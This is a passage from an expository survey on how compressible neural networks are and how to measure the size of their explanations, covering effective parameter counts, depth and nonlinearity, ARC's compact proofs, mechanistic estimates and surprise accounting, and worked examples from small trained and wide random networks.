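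Suppose a layer takes 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, but its input features occupy only ten directions. The layer has a million weights but contributes 20,000 to the sum. It takes about 10,000 numbers to describe the ten directions and another 10,000 to describe where the layer sends them. The remaining weights act on directions that the input features don't occupy.

Li and Xu report that effective ranks fell during training, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers ended with an effective rank near zero. Larger networks often had a smaller total effective rank. This is stronger evidence of compression than a falling ratio of effective to actual parameters, which could fall just because parameters were added. The results also cover networks that learn nonlinear features, where the linear formulas are not guaranteed to hold.

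A layer with an effective rank near zero can still be useful, because the count gives little weight to any direction that is weak at the chosen resolution, even if a later layer amplifies it. Computing the bound from training data alone also requires the training features to represent the relevant directions in the whole population. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this condition.

### Replacing wide layers with narrow ones

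A wide network may also be compressible because no single neuron has much influence. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie, 2026) proves this for "strongly dense" ReLU networks. For any tolerance ε, every such network can be approximated to within ε on all inputs between 0 and 1 by a network whose width does not depend on the original width.

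The theorem assumes a fixed depth, equal hidden widths, weights and biases between −B and B, and layers that divide each sum by the number of terms. Every connection then has an influence of order one over the width. The proof treats the network as a large, dense graph and uses the weak regularity lemma to sort its nodes into a limited number of groups, so that the average weights between groups approximate the whole graph. The smaller network needs only enough neurons to represent these groups.

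The guaranteed width is too large for the theorem to shrink any real network. With one input, one hidden layer, one output, B = 4 and ε = 0.1, that width has more than 63 million digits.

Much of this size comes from requiring accuracy on every input. If only the average error on the data matters, a sampling argument shows that a network with one hidden layer can be far narrower. Its output is an average of one term per neuron, plus a bias. If every term lies between −C and C, the average of m randomly chosen terms has a root-mean-square error of at most C/√m. This bound holds at each input and so on average over the data, and at least one choice of m neurons must do as well as the average choice. With ten thousand neurons, the error is at most 0.01C, however wide the original network was. Rauchwerger and colleagues reject sampling because it gives no guarantee for all inputs at once, but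 an effective number of parameters only has to be defined relative to a data distribution.

The assumption about weight size is harder to avoid. Networks usually start with weights of about one over the square root of the width, which is 0.01 at a width of 10,000. If the layer divides by its width, the weight has to be 100 to have the same effect, and at a width of one million it has to be 1,000. A fixed bound B on the weights therefore excludes typical networks once they are wide enough.

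Strongly dense networks are compressible, but Rauchwerger and colleagues show that, with enough inputs, these networks cannot approximate every function whose slope is at most 1, even with unlimited width. For one hidden layer, one output and B = 4, the proof applies only when there are more than 18 billion inputs, so it sets no practical limit on such networks.

### When depth shortens the description

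Merging layers does not always save parameters, even in a linear network. With five hidden neurons instead of 100, a linear 784–5–10 network without biases has 3,970 weights, but its merged matrix has 7,840 entries.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) give another linear example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. Written as a single matrix, the transform of 1,024 numbers has about a million nonzero entries (1,024²). The fast Fourier transform does the same calculation with ten sparse matrices, each with two nonzero entries per row, for a total of 20,480.

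Nonlinear networks can gain much more from depth. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons with a smooth activation σ can multiply two numbers:

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / (4σ″(0)).

If we expand σ in powers of its input, the constant and linear terms cancel, and the quadratic terms leave 4σ″(0)uv in the numerator. The network can make the approximation as accurate as desired by first shrinking u and v and then enlarging the result.

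To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on for five rounds. This takes 31 multiplications at four neurons each, or 124 neurons, which Lin and colleagues round up to 4n, or 128. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2³² neurons, about 4.3 billion, and that this many is enough. Nonlinearity keeps the deep network from collapsing into one layer, which is an advantage here because the collapsed version would be vastly larger.

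The lower bound applies to smooth activations and to networks that can reach any desired accuracy. With a fixed tolerance and data distribution, the gap between one-layer and deep networks can vanish. If the 32 inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their product is usually so small that a network that always outputs zero has a root-mean-square error of about 0.00000002. If every input is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when the sum is 32, and a single sigmoid neuron can detect that. The neuron count also doesn't measure how precise the weights must be. If the one-layer network shrinks its inputs tenfold, it has to enlarge the result by a factor of 10³², so its weights must be far more precise than the deep network's.

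### What nonlinearity blocks

When neurons switch on and off across the inputs, nonlinearity prevents their layers from being merged exactly, but it doesn't prevent approximate compression. Four-bit rounding showed this for language models, and Jacot and Li and Xu found low ranks in nonlinear networks. These results depend on training and the data, so they don't guarantee that every deep network will compress well.

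The function a network computes limits compression more firmly than its depth or nonlinearity does. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs, so most of them need about 2ⁿ bits to describe, whatever the architecture, or roughly a billion bits for 30 inputs. A linear network cannot compute most of these functions, so it is compressible partly because it can express so little. Depth shortens the description only when the function has structure that the layers can reuse, such as repeated multiplication.

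## How is the size of an explanation measured?

Reducing a network's weights to four bits barely changes its behaviour, but doesn't make the network easier to understand. An explanation has to account for the behaviour, for example by showing why the error rate is low.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list three ways to measure how simple an explanation is: the number of entities it includes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. An account of a circuit with five attention heads includes five entities whether each head's job is simple or takes pages to describe, but its length in bits is greater in the second case.

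These numbers are informative only together with a standard that the explanation has to meet, because the smallest explanation is otherwise an empty one. The three standards that yield a size are a proof, an estimate, and a count of coincidences. Much of the work on them comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use explanations of neural networks to predict the networks' rare failures.

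### Compact proofs

A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model and takes less work to check than running the model on every input. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a range of possible proofs, from brute force, which tests every input and gives the exact accuracy, to a trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0 percent. Between these, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a tighter bound for the same length.

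This standard therefore gives a curve instead of a single size. To get one number, we have to fix the bound, for instance at 90 percent accuracy, and measure the length of the shortest proof that reaches it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), the host describes the idea as a benchmark in which we turn an interpretation of a network into a proof and score it on some combination of tightness and length.

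A proof must allow for the worst case. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5, and a hundred minor interactions inside the network each add or subtract 0.01. Together they could subtract 1, so a proof that only bounds each one separately can't guarantee that any answer is correct. If their signs behave like coin tosses, the chance that they subtract 0.5 or more is about 3 in 10 million. A tighter proof would have to rule out the bad combinations of signs, which could take a great deal of work even if the signs follow no pattern. A proof can therefore be long partly because it has to show that nothing interesting is happening. For this reason, ARC considers provable guarantees unrealistic for large networks.

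### Mechanistic estimates

A mechanistic estimate is a best guess, without a guarantee, at a network's average behaviour, deduced from the weights. It treats parts of the calculation as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, in the formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with random inputs, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. The correct value is 1/8, and the explanation that corrects the estimate is that both brackets contain x₂.

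A mechanistic estimate can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried. A statistician would estimate an average near 1. Without an explanation for the 1s, a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it would still use an average of 0 for the untested inputs.

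ARC judges these estimates by their error for a given amount of computation and compares them with sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output. If a network is 95 percent accurate, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 runs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

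Here, the size of an explanation is the length of the advice that the estimator receives in addition to the weights. With no other requirement, the advice could just contain the answer, since twenty bits are enough to specify an accuracy to about one part in a million. ARC prevents this by requiring one explanation to work for many questions. The input is split into a context c and a remainder x, and the estimator must predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. Listing the answers for every context would make the advice far too long.

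### Surprise accounting

Proofs and estimates each have two scores in different units. Surprise accounting puts both in bits so that we can add them:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. ARC also describes this count as the number of free parameters in the explanation. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

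ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs. Its two halves, with seven gates each, read the same inputs and feed a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would have probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the behaviour starts with 256 bits of surprise.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
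|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Noting this takes one bit and reduces the surprise per input from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), about 0.415. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes one bit for each of 15 pairs of connections and has almost no benefit alone. Combined with the seven pairs of gates, however, the pattern shows that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains to be explained.

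By this standard, a long list can be a good explanation. If a network has memorized unrelated facts, a lookup table of those facts may have the lowest total surprise of any explanation. If the network instead uses a general rule, an explanation based on that rule should have a lower total than the table.

### When is an explanation complete?

We can use the total to judge which of two explanations is better, but not whether an even better one exists. ARC therefore compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If a random draw would have some feature with probability 2⁻ᵏ, producing that feature on purpose takes k bits of optimization. ARC built one half of its circuit at random and derived the other half from it. Random choices would have produced all 23 matching features with probability 2⁻²³, so the construction took 23 bits of optimization, the same number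 of bits that the explanation uses.

ARC applies the same test to neural networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks. It counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Weights stored in b bits have at most 2ᵇ possible settings, so selecting one setting takes at most b bits of optimization. For a network with ten 32-bit weights, the limit is 320 bits.

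The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has ten weights: two input weights, four recurrent weights between its two hidden neurons, and four output weights. It has no biases. The network is recurrent, meaning that it processes its inputs one at a time and applies the same weights at each step. Its inputs are two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and it must give the position of the second largest, which with two numbers is the smaller one.

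Rescaling the neurons makes the input weights 1 and −1 without changing the function. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold

A = ReLU(x₁ − a₁·ReLU(x₀) + b₁·ReLU(−x₀)),

B = ReLU(−x₁ + b₂·ReLU(x₀) − a₂·ReLU(−x₀)).

In the trained network, a₁ and a₂ lie between 0 and 1, and b₁ and b₂ are at least 1. The answer depends on the sign of

D = qB − pA,

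where p and q are positive. The network picks the second position if D is positive and the first if D is negative.

The mechanism is clearest when a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ all equal 1. Since ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) = x₀, the neurons then hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only the neuron with the positive difference is active, and it always gives the right answer. ARC built this version by hand with ten weights, each 1 or −1.

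In the trained network, both neurons are active for some inputs. The plane of inputs divides into six regions, and within each one D has the form k₀x₀ − k₁x₁ with positive coefficients. One neuron is active in four of the regions, and both are active in the other two. For example, when both are active and x₀ is positive,

D = (pa₁ + qb₂)x₀ − (p + q)x₁.

The line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, runs through the two regions where both neurons are active. In those regions, the network is right on both sides of the line only if k₀ equals k₁. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, and ARC counts this near-equality as surprise.

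| Feature checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in the four one-neuron regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients, in the two other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Each near-equality counts as 11 bits because two unrelated numbers would agree that closely about once in 2¹¹ tries. The remaining mismatch tilts the network's dividing line slightly, so the network misclassifies a thin wedge of inputs on either side of the origin. The wedges make up about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, of all inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. The surprise given the explanation is therefore almost zero.

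This count is slightly too high. When only B is active and x₀ is positive, D = q(b₂x₀ − x₁), so the earlier check that b₂ is at least 1 already determines which coefficient is larger. The same holds in the other three one-neuron regions. The four comparisons therefore add no new coincidence, so 36 bits are enough.

ARC considers this network fully understood because training probably had to produce the two near-equalities, so 40 bits plausibly match the optimization that went into it. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the optimization, and the 320-bit limit is too loose to test the claim. The method also checks every region separately, which becomes impractical in deeper networks, where the number of regions can grow exponentially.

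### Why surprise accounting is not MDL

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length (MDL) principle, since both add the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits still needed once the explanation is given. ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion. But ARC's Jacob Hilton says that MDL is used to choose a model for a data set, whereas surprise accounting is used to score an explanation of a model that someone has already chosen.

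If we treat the gate circuit's 256 inputs and their outputs as data, MDL would replace the circuit with one that always outputs TRUE, whatever its inputs. That is a much shorter description of the data, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with its fourteen gates in two halves, never outputs FALSE.

The ten-weight network gives a similar contrast. The hand-built version is a short program for the task, since its weights take ten bits to specify once the architecture is fixed, and it makes fewer mistakes than the trained version. But the trained network reaches its low error rate with unequal weights that happen to balance, and an explanation of the network has to account for that balance. A short description of what a network does can therefore leave out most of what needs explaining about how it does it.

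Both methods depend on a convention. An MDL code length depends on the code that sender and receiver agree on, and surprise depends on a reference class, the set of alternatives against which something counts as a coincidence. The OR gate counted as one bit because ARC treated AND and OR as the only options and equally likely. If all sixteen two-input gates had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as four bits. Hilton acknowledges that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this makes a formal theory harder to develop. A size in bits is therefore meaningful only relative to a reference class, just as the learning coefficient is relative to a loss.

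### Low-loss volume as a measure of optimization

We need an estimate of the bits of optimization to apply ARC's criterion to a larger network. The negative logarithm of the low-loss volume is a natural candidate, although this link is inferred rather than established.

If training consisted of drawing weights at random from the initialization distribution until the loss was low enough, and a fraction V of draws succeeded, then finding a successful draw would take −log₂ V bits of selection. The number of bits b used to store the weights sets an upper limit on this measure, because if all 2ᵇ settings are equally likely and at least one works, V is at least 2⁻ᵇ and selection takes at most b bits.

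The same quantity limits how small an explanation can be. Suppose an explanation consists of checks that together guarantee a low loss, and we measure its surprise relative to the initialization. Every parameter setting that passes the checks then lies in the low-loss region, so the chance of passing is at most V, and the explanation's surprise is at least −log₂ V. If an explanation of this kind were complete, most of the low-loss region would pass its checks.

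In the ten-weight network, halving the permitted error rate requires both near-equalities to be twice as exact, which adds one bit of surprise for each. The volume of suitable weights near this solution shrinks by a factor of four, so both counts rise by two bits. The bits for signs and sizes don't change. They belong to the constant c in the volume law, so an estimate based only on the learning coefficient λ would leave them out.

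Volume also governs Bayesian learning, as the free energy formula showed, and *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* notes this for a two-layer linear network. But replacing the volume with its leading term, λ·log(1/ε), is riskier. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that approximations from singular learning theory can have very large errors with finite data, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

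Gradient descent also doesn't pick weights at random from the low-loss region. If it reliably ends in a small part of that region, for example because weight decay favours small weights, it has applied more than −log₂ V bits of selection. An explanation of the particular trained network could then need more than −log₂ V bits and still meet ARC's standard.

### Can an explanation be larger than the network?

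In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considered the hope that explanations need no more parameters than the models they explain. If that holds, an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" are correlated in the output of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would need at most 175 billion. People couldn't read such an explanation, but a computer might be able to search for it while the model trained.

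ARC immediately gave a counterexample, the Game of Life. In this game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its neighbours. The rule might take 200 bits to state. But a regularity in how the grid develops could depend on a pattern of 250 cells, which can take 250 bits to describe, and other regularities could depend on much larger patterns. The explanation can be longer than the rule because applying the rule many times to many cells creates patterns that are not specified in the rule.

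ARC responded by changing the bound. Such a pattern can affect the grid noticeably only if it appears often enough by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. ARC now conjectured that the difficulty of finding an explanation is limited by the computation needed to find the model and run it, whatever the model's size.

By 2025, ARC was again limiting the size of explanations. The matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* requires an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the number of parameters. One reason is practical: ARC wants to learn the explanation alongside the network, with a similar amount of computation per step. The other is that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for an object to have much more non-redundant structure than its size.

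This limit is plausible only because the explanation no longer has to contain every detail. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs but only the first ten matter, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that the other inputs don't matter, but it can leave out the 49 percent because the estimator can compute that by running all 1,024 cases. Under the principle, structure therefore increases the size of the explanation, while accidental details increase only the amount of computation.

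Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says that for a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that can help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need n bits of advice in addition to the explanation.

The additional advice is necessary because someone can look for coincidences before choosing a question. Among 1,024 unrelated questions, we should expect about one in which ten accidental details all point the same way. An explanation of the network's general structure wouldn't predict that question's answer, but choosing one question out of 1,024 takes ten bits, and ten bits of advice can compensate for that choice.

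At 16 bits per parameter, an explanation of this size would fill two terabytes. ARC accepts this and expects an algorithm to use the explanation, since no person could. So even if the conjecture is true, a network with a small effective number of parameters may not have an explanation that people can understand.

Some explanations should be far smaller than the weights. A million random weights have no short description, but we can state everything important about them by saying how they were drawn. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses this distinction to propose that advice should be a compression of the network that describes the typical set the weights belong to, without recording which member they are. The length of the shortest such description is called sophistication. A short program and a seed can regenerate AlphaZero's weights, and the advice for it might be a series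 of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, David Matolcsi questions whether such explanations exist and whether anyone could find them. He worked at ARC until January 2025 and left because of doubts about its plan.

His main concern is facts that a network has picked up from its data. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the reasons for this lie in American history, not in the weights. When we explain a network, we have to take some such facts as given. But if we could take any regularity as given, we could include "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and the explanation would be short and useless. The size of an explanation therefore depends on which regularities we allow ourselves to leave unexplained.

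A second objection is that an explanation might include ideas the network never learned. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A method that rewards short, unified explanations would favor explaining both facts by gravity, which the model never discovered. Searching for such explanations could take far more computation than training, and the computing budget might run out before the search reached the parts of the network that matter for safety.

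Matolcsi also doubts the underlying principle that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably simple explanation. He cites the Hadamard conjecture, which states that square grids of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exist for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument and found none.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's view had changed since Matolcsi left. The plan now separates facts about the data from the network's own computation. Facts about an unknown data distribution have to be learned from examples, but given those facts, ARC expects to explain everything the network computes. For instance, it should be possible to calculate how losing a queen affects a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing test games. ARC would also prefer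 simple facts to complicated ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

This reply is fairly convincing about size. If a network stores the apple and the Moon as separate facts, an explanation can do the same, and it will be no larger than the network even if nobody discovers that gravity explains both. The reply is less convincing about search, because a short explanation can exist and still be very hard to find. ARC also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If the structure in a network's weights could be hidden in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates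 it.

The reply is also still a plan. ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he sees a less than 50 percent chance that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena.

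## Do depth and nonlinearity make explanations longer?

Each hidden neuron of a ReLU network is either on or off, and within any region of inputs where no neuron switches, the network is one linear function. An explanation could go through these regions one by one, as ARC did for its ten-weight network, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. ARC's standard for full understanding allows an explanation at most as many bits of surprise as there are bits in the weights, and ARC points out that a region-by-region explanation would then far exceed this limit.

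In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also compare linear layers with layers separated by ReLUs. If k layers with m × m weights are linear, they merge into one matrix with m² parameters. With ReLUs between them, the effective parameter count is km², and Yip and colleagues expect the complexity to grow exponentially with depth. For ten layers of width 100, the two counts are 10,000 and 100,000. These counts depend only on the architecture, and a network with particular weights can have a much shorter explanation.

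Take a network in which every layer has two neurons and computes

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Forty layers that each apply T in turn compute a function with 2⁴⁰ linear pieces, about 1.1 trillion, although the network has only 241 weights and biases, which take up 7,712 bits at 32 bits each. An explanation that used one bit per piece would be far longer than the network's own description. But each layer folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length, so uniformly distributed inputs stay uniformly distributed and the average output is ½ at any depth.

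The number of regions therefore makes it hard to check each one, but not necessarily hard to explain the network. It is harder to determine whether trained networks also have structure that makes these checks unnecessary.

### Proofs about networks that find a maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no layers of ordinary neurons and 8,320 weights. Its nonlinearity is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

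The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 31 gets about 77 percent of the attention when the next largest number is 30. The order of the numbers hardly matters. From this account the researchers derived 102 ways to prove a minimum accuracy, including these:

| Proof | Operations, about | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions, about |
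|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the rearrangement described below | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Check pairs, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The second proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. For (3, 17, 40, 9), the simpler inputs include (3, 3, 40, 9) and (17, 17, 40, 9). Checking only the simpler inputs cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

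Checking only pairs takes even less computation, but the proof must then bound parts of the calculation separately even when they depend on the same number. Suppose two parts contribute y and −y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. Their sum is never below 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10. We can avoid this loose bound by moving the second part's average over z, which is −y + 0.05, into the first part. The separate minimums are then 0.05 and −0.05, which add up to 0. This kind of rearrangement doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation. It was possible because the researchers knew which parts of the network barely vary.

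The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters that someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Running every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs. Checking combinations of three numbers leaves about 16,000 dimensions, and the proofs that check pairs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. These counts are far smaller than the number of entries in a full table of outputs, but even the smallest is about half the number of weights. Gross and colleagues also found no way to prove with little computation that the head copies correctly, so they had to multiply out the matrices involved.

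### Small errors and worst cases

The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. A rank-one matrix approximates this product very well, because the product's largest singular value is about 620 times its second largest. Approximating each matrix in the product separately would take less computation, but Gross and colleagues found that the resulting proof guarantees nothing. A proof must allow for the worst case, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

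Depth makes this problem worse. If each layer adds an error e and can magnify earlier errors by a factor of up to K, the worst-case error after L layers is

e·(1 + K + K² + ... + K^(L−1)).

For a large random matrix that preserves the length of a typical vector, K is about 2, so the bound for ten layers is 1,023e. If the errors are independent, the total is typically only about 3.2e.

This failure can occur without nonlinearity. The matrices in the attention scores are linear, so multiplying them together solves the problem, though it takes more computation. If there were a nonlinear layer between them, they couldn't be combined this way.

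Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up. If so, compact proofs face a barrier even for networks that behave simply. Mechanistic estimates could avoid this barrier because they don't provide guarantees, and the researchers suggest them for future work.

### A ReLU layer as an integral

Yip and colleagues studied a layer of 512 ReLU neurons in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but had checked the layer only by running it on every input. That check takes work proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. With 3,481 inputs and 65,536 weights entering the neurons, the product is about 228 million. Yip and colleagues wanted a check that took work proportional to the sum, about 69,000.

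The network represents numbers as angles at a few frequencies, four in their main example. For inputs a and b and frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59, each neuron has its own angle φ and computes roughly ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]. It then adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral:

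∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer.

Each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle under a curve. Since the curve's slope never exceeds 2, the positions and widths of the rectangles limit the error for all inputs at once. To get a meaningful relative error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(z) into |z|/2 + z/2 and bounded only the first term. The second term is linear, so a 59 × 59 table describes it.

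For the four frequencies, the proven bound on the relative error was between 48 and 70 percent, while the actual error was between 3 and 5 percent. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but the researchers know of no efficient way to calculate the cancellation. They also trained 150 more networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Among those 100, the actual error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the network-frequency pairs.

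This is good evidence that nonlinearity alone doesn't prevent a short explanation. Widening the layer wouldn't lengthen the explanation and could tighten the bound, because the rectangles would be narrower. The looseness of the bound looks like a limit of the method. However, the network has only one nonlinear layer, and modular addition is an unusually regular task.

The integral also leaves out part of the mechanism. It comes with a factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, and when this is near zero, the frequency k barely helps to separate right from wrong answers. A formula with this factor explained 86 percent of the variance in the network's scores, but the same formula without it explained 98 percent. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a term that favours the correct answer when the factor is small. An explanation can pass a formal test on one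 part of a calculation and still miss something important to the whole calculation.

### Proofs from learned features

These proofs required a lot of manual work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method based on a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activations in many layers with one list of features. Only a few features are active at a time. The experiments mainly used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories.

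The proof tracks features from layer to layer, and nonlinearity makes them interact. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Applying ReLU to each feature separately would give 3 and 0, which sum to 3. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. The resulting bound is useful within a single layer of neurons but guarantees nothing for the whole model. Later layers also magnify errors from earlier ones, as in the formula above.

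Some of this error comes from the choice of features rather than from the network. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied 30 percent of the total absolute input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions between features raised this to 60 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. In the model's second layer, a crosscoder trained this way kept 63 percent of its benefit when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary one. The experiments don't show whether better features would also stop errors from growing with depth.

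### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC has tried to explain larger relatives of its ten-weight recurrent network. One has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters. It takes three numbers and outputs the position of the second largest with 98.5 percent accuracy. Even for a network this size, ARC thought that checking every region was inadequate, so it used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting accuracy estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC considers the network more or less fully understood, and built a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

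The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do. One holds the largest of the earlier inputs, or zero if they are all negative, and another holds how much the latest input raises that maximum. The other three compare the latest input with a running maximum, which for two of them leaves out one earlier number. ARC used the same idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 percent of the time.

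The analysis stopped there. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

Martin Keane, an outside reader, later extended the analysis and found that the network is right every time if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Once the positions of these two are fixed, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable, so the later steps combine into a single linear map. There are only 90 ordered pairs of positions, far fewer cases than one would expect from counting regions. When the largest number comes first, three directions explain 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the output scores.

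However, the network makes no mistakes on these simplified inputs, so its 4.7 percent error rate must come from the other eight numbers, which this analysis sets to zero. An estimate of the network's accuracy would have to include those eight numbers. ARC's Hilton asked Keane for such an estimate, and later described progress on these networks as fairly marginal.

Nobody has shown that the 432-parameter network has no short explanation, so this is a limit of present methods. It is a severe limit because language models, which can easily do the same task, have millions of times as many parameters.

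### Wide random networks

ARC has had more success with much larger, untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any input.

The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of them, which is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ set by its weights. Its average ReLU output is therefore exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In the next layer, each neuron adds up many of these outputs, so its input is only nearly Gaussian. The algorithm corrects for this by carrying forward cumulants, which are statistics of the activations. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from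 a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor of the width n, up to a constant factor, when high accuracy is required. In ReLU networks of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it fell behind sampling when K reached 4.

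Depth therefore hurts, but perhaps not exponentially. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers, the squared error relative to the output's variance is at most

c·(L/n)^K,

where c depends only on K. Doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8 when K = 3, and doubling the width would cancel the increase. They don't know whether any method can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising.

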